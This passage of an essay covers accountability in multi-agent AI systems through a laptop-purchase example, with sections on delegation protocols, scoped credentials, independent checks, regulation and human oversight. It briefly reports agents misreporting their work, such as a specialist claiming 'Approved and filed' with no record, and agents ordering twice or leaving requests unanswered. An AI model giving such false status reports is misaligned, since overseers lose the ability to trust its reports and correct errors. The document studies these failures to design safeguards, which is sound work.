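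The buyer might instead refuse, because nobody has checked who owns supplier A and the buyer can't access the company register. The order then stays with the planner, which can ask the researcher to check the supplier before offering the buyer the order again.

If the buyer doesn't answer by 4.30, the offer lapses and the planner can safely start another buyer, because the first never had permission to order. A buyer that accepts and then stops responding is more dangerous, because it may already have ordered. Before reassigning the task, the program has to withdraw that buyer's permission and check the ordering account for an order with the same task number. If it finds an order that the supplier hasn't confirmed, a person should decide what to do.

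Tomašev and colleagues similarly would let a system reassign a failed task automatically if its effects are easy to undo, but would have it stop or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible. They also warn that barely qualified agents may pass a task back and forth, and suggest waiting periods or rising fees to prevent this. A small company could instead send a task to a person after two refusals.

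Language models may accept tasks too readily for their acceptance to mean much. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. They argue that for current models, this zone covers nearly anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. An agent's acceptance establishes that it is responsible for the task, but is weak evidence that it can do the task.

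### The contract net

Most of these rules have precedents in Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, which describes how a network of processors can share out tasks without a central controller. In its main example, a simulation, processors and sensors spread over a large area build up a map of vehicle traffic. A processor with a task to give out is the manager of that task, and the one that carries it out is the contractor:

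1. The manager announces the task, with a short description, the conditions for bidding, the information a bid should contain and a deadline for bids.
2. Idle processors rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
3. The manager chooses a bid and awards the contract.
4. The contractor reports the result, sometimes with interim reports along the way.

A contractor can split its task and award the parts to other processors. It manages those parts while remaining the contractor for the whole task, so every piece of work has one processor doing it and another monitoring it. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again.

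Bids are binding, so a winning bidder can't refuse the work. But a manager that has already chosen a processor can skip the bidding and award it the task directly. That processor must then accept or refuse, with a reason. Smith separates this answer from the automatic signal that a message arrived intact. Likewise, in the laptop order, proof that the planner's note was delivered doesn't show that the buyer has accepted the job.

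Smith's protocol also lets a manager find out why an announcement attracted no bids. The manager can demand an immediate response, and processors reply that they are busy, ineligible or giving priority to other tasks. The manager can wait if all are busy, but may have to loosen the conditions if all are ineligible.

Announcing a failed task again carries little risk when the task is to analyse sensor signals, because repeating the analysis does no harm. But if the task is to buy something, announcing it again can lead to a second order.

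### Telling the others that a goal is met or impossible

Suppose finance refuses the spending on Wednesday. The planner has its answer and could reasonably stop work, but the buyer would keep waiting until the quote expires. The theory of joint intentions explains why the planner isn't finished.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with an example in which driver A is leading driver B home until B recognises the way. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does. If B has to pull over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop. The convoy can therefore break up even though both drivers mean well.

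What the drivers need is a joint commitment. Each agent x that shares a goal p with an agent y has to be in one of three states:

| What x believes | What x has to aim for |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet settles whether p will be achieved | Achieving p |
| p has been achieved | Making this mutually believed |
| p can never be achieved | Making this mutually believed |

In the notation of Levesque and colleagues, slightly simplified, the last row is

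BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))

BEL means "believes", □¬p means that p will never be true, and ◇ means "eventually". MB is mutual belief, in which both agents believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. The commitment lasts until the agents mutually believe that the goal is met, it is impossible, or the reason for it no longer holds. Neither agent can drop the goal just because it suspects that the other has.

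The planner therefore has to tell the buyer that finance has refused, and the buyer has to tell the planner once it has placed the order. Cohen and Levesque kept this duty in *Teamwork* (1991), as a student's critique on MIT OpenCourseWare explains. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* later implemented it in a program called STEAM, in which agents' commitments to one another determine when they send messages.

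The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief, which is doubtful when messages can get lost. The planner sends the refusal and the buyer confirms it, but the buyer doesn't know whether its confirmation arrived. A confirmation of the confirmation has the same problem. In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues suggest building an expiry date into the commitment. If the buyer's permission to order expires at noon on Friday, it ends then whether or not any message gets through. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) shows that agents can act jointly without standard common belief, and that a variant tied to the agents' actions is enough.

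Agents may not carry out a duty to inform, and lead agents often file their work with requests still open. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, current software for communication between agents can't distinguish a pending request from a deadlock. A task list can enforce part of the duty by keeping the purchase open until every task on it is closed.

### Passing on authority without enlarging it

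The buyer also needs the right to place the order. Before accepting anything, the ordering account can check the buyer's credential, a signed digital record of what its holder may do. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), this check should establish that the other party is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that it has permission for this action.

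When an agent passes authority on, the new permission should be no wider than the old one. If the company permits a set of actions A₀, the planner A₁ and the buyer A₂, then

A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

For the laptops, the company and the planner could each issue a credential:

| Issuer and holder | What it covers | Expiry | Can the holder pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to planner | Up to 40 laptops at up to 900 euros each, not from the barred supplier, with finance's signature | End of Friday | Once |
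| Planner to buyer | 40 laptops from supplier A at 870 euros each, with finance's signature | Friday noon | No |

When the buyer submits an order, the ordering account checks both signatures and confirms that the planner's credential permits nothing that the company's forbids and that neither credential has expired or been withdrawn. It then checks for finance's signature and compares the order with the limits. Afterwards, an investigator can follow the signatures from the order back to the company.

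*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes CAPMAS, a system that uses macaroons, which are tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. A model may choose the wrong restrictions, but the cryptography prevents any later agent from gaining extra rights. In other designs, a custodian keeps the credential, checks the agent's request and carries out the operation, so the agent never holds it.

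However, narrowing each credential doesn't limit total spending. A planner with authority over 36,000 euros could give two buyers 36,000 each. Both credentials would pass the subset test, and the company could spend 72,000 euros. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that reserves the money against both a limit per transaction and an overall limit, then issues a credential that works only once. If a stalled buyer and its replacement have to draw on the same reservation, only one of them can order.

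Withdrawing authority can be complicated when several agents delegate to the same agent. Under VERA, another system in the survey, cancelling one delegation doesn't remove the shared agent's authority if an independent chain of authorisation still covers it.

These tools are easiest to use inside one company. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that others can verify. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions, so a program at one firm may be unable to tell whether another firm's "buy hardware" is narrower than "place orders". The payments industry has gone further for single transactions. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authorisation in a signed mandate tied to the transaction's contents, and returns a receipt.

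Turning an ordinary request into permissions is harder than designing the token, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). A user who writes "triage these tickets" states a goal, and a model has to infer which actions it covers. If the intake agent misreads the office manager's request and the company's credential authorizes a three-year support contract as a result, the order will be wrong even though every later signature is valid. A person should therefore approve the credential at the start of the chain.

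### Who should check the work

In a chain where A delegates to B and B delegates to C, Tomašev and colleagues want B to check C's work and sign a statement about it. A then checks B's work and the signed statement, but doesn't inspect C directly. They also recommend dividing a task until each part has a result that someone can verify.

This keeps the amount of checking manageable in a long chain. But A learns about C only from B, and B's statement is another handoff note. In one negotiation described in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a specialist reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent found no approval record where one should have been. A signature would have proved who made the report, but not that it was true.

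A checker that reads only the sender's note adds little. Suppose the planner writes "supplier approved" and a checking agent reads the note. By the data processing inequality, the checker's verdict can't contain more information about the supplier than the note does, apart from what the model already knew. The checker may notice that a total in the note doesn't match the price and quantity, but it won't discover that the supplier is a barred firm using a new name.

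Two checkers can also make the same mistake. If each misses an error with probability m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Suppose, for illustration, that two agents each miss a fifth of errors. Together they miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, 12% if the correlation is 0.5, and 20% if they always miss the same errors. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs, so a second copy of the planner is probably a poor checker even if it sees all the evidence.

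A good checker therefore needs evidence that the sender didn't write, and should preferably use a different method. For the laptops, a program can compare the order with the credentials and check finance's own records for the approval. The researcher proposed the supplier, so a different agent can look up the supplier's owner in the company register. The ordering account should block the order until it has both results. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such checks take time and money, and would exempt short, low-stakes tasks.

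### The measures and the four gaps

None of these measures closes all four accountability gaps in the laptop purchase:

| Gap | Acceptance and deadlines | Limited, signed credentials | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers the supplier | Closed, if the buyer owns the order until delivery | No help | No help, unless it looks for unanswered messages |
| Two buyers place the same order | Mostly closed, but a stalled buyer may already have ordered | Closed, if only one order can use the reservation | Helps, if the checker looks in the ordering account |
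| Each agent assumes another has screened the supplier | Helps, if screening is a task with its own owner | Helps, if the account requires a signed screening result | Closed, if the checker uses the company register and can stop the order |
| Nobody can trace the support contract | Shows who accepted the order, but not who wanted the contract | Blocks the contract, or shows who authorised it | Helps, if the checker has the original request |

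The acceptance rules cover only tasks that somebody thought to list. A year later, the supplier may write about something outside all of them, such as a recall of faulty batteries. The company needs a person to receive whatever no agent owns, and legal responsibility also falls on a person or an organisation.

### Law, guidance and proposals

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that buys a high-risk system becomes its provider if it sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it. A company also becomes the provider if it starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. The original provider then normally has to cooperate with the new one and share information.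 Component suppliers have to agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access it needs. Deployers have to follow the instructions, keep logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These value-chain duties are law, but the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and buying laptops wouldn't count as high-risk anyway. The Act also assigns duties system by system, so a company that combines agents from several developers first has to establish who the provider of the combination is. Often, the provider will be the company itself.

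California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. This rules out the defense that the buyer agent acted by itself, but it doesn't determine how the developer and the company share the loss.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 but not yet enacted, would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules. It would treat a deployer like a developer if the deployer substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it.

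Singapore has opted for guidance rather than new law, with its Infocomm Media Development Authority launching a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updating it in May. The update drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and expanded the guidance on multi-agent risks, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* explains that the framework encourages organisations to allocate responsibilities internally and among the other firms involved, and to require human approval at significant checkpoints. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore launches governance framework for agentic AI* notes that the framework treats people as ultimately accountable.

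Work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper for a project on how to identify agents and control their permissions. It received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST's agent initiatives aren't binding, but its frameworks often influence what regulators expect and buyers require (Pillsbury, *NIST AI Agent Standards*).

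Contracts can assign some of the responsibility that the law leaves unassigned. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that liability should follow the chain of agreements. If A delegates work to B, B delegates it to C, and C's mistake costs A money, A claims from B and B claims from C. This can work between companies, but agents have no money of their own, so a firm or an insurer has to stand ready to pay the claims against each one.

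### A named owner without control

Under the acceptance rules, tasks that no agent completes go to a person. For the laptops, the obvious person is the purchasing manager, who may have had little to do with what went wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

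One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators thought a valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. A manager who sees "supplier approved" on a screen is in much the same position. If agents send the manager 300 orders a day and each takes a minute to review properly, the reviews take five hours. The manager will probably start approving orders without reading them, and the company will still be able to blame the manager if something goes wrong.

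One reply is that the manager doesn't need control over every order to be fairly accountable for the system. A manager who can set spending limits, withdraw credentials and shut the buyer down can answer for how they use those powers. Thompson's overseers have duties of this kind. The reply fails if another department sets the limits and the manager can only click "approve".

Tomašev and colleagues, citing Elish, propose asking people for input less often so that they give it proper attention. Routine orders would go through, while uncertain or critical ones would require the person to give reasons. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a long chain where an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Since an agent can't pay damages, its operator would bear the liability under the first option.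 Under the second, a person makes the decision while they can still prevent the harm.

These replies depend on the person being able to judge the cases that reach them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people who no longer do routine work lose the experience they need for the difficult exceptions, and suggest occasionally giving them tasks that an agent could have done. A purchasing manager who hasn't compared suppliers for two years may have the authority to stop a bad order but no longer be able to recognise one. If the company has also given the manager no time to check orders, the executives who set up the job that way bear more responsibility than the manager.
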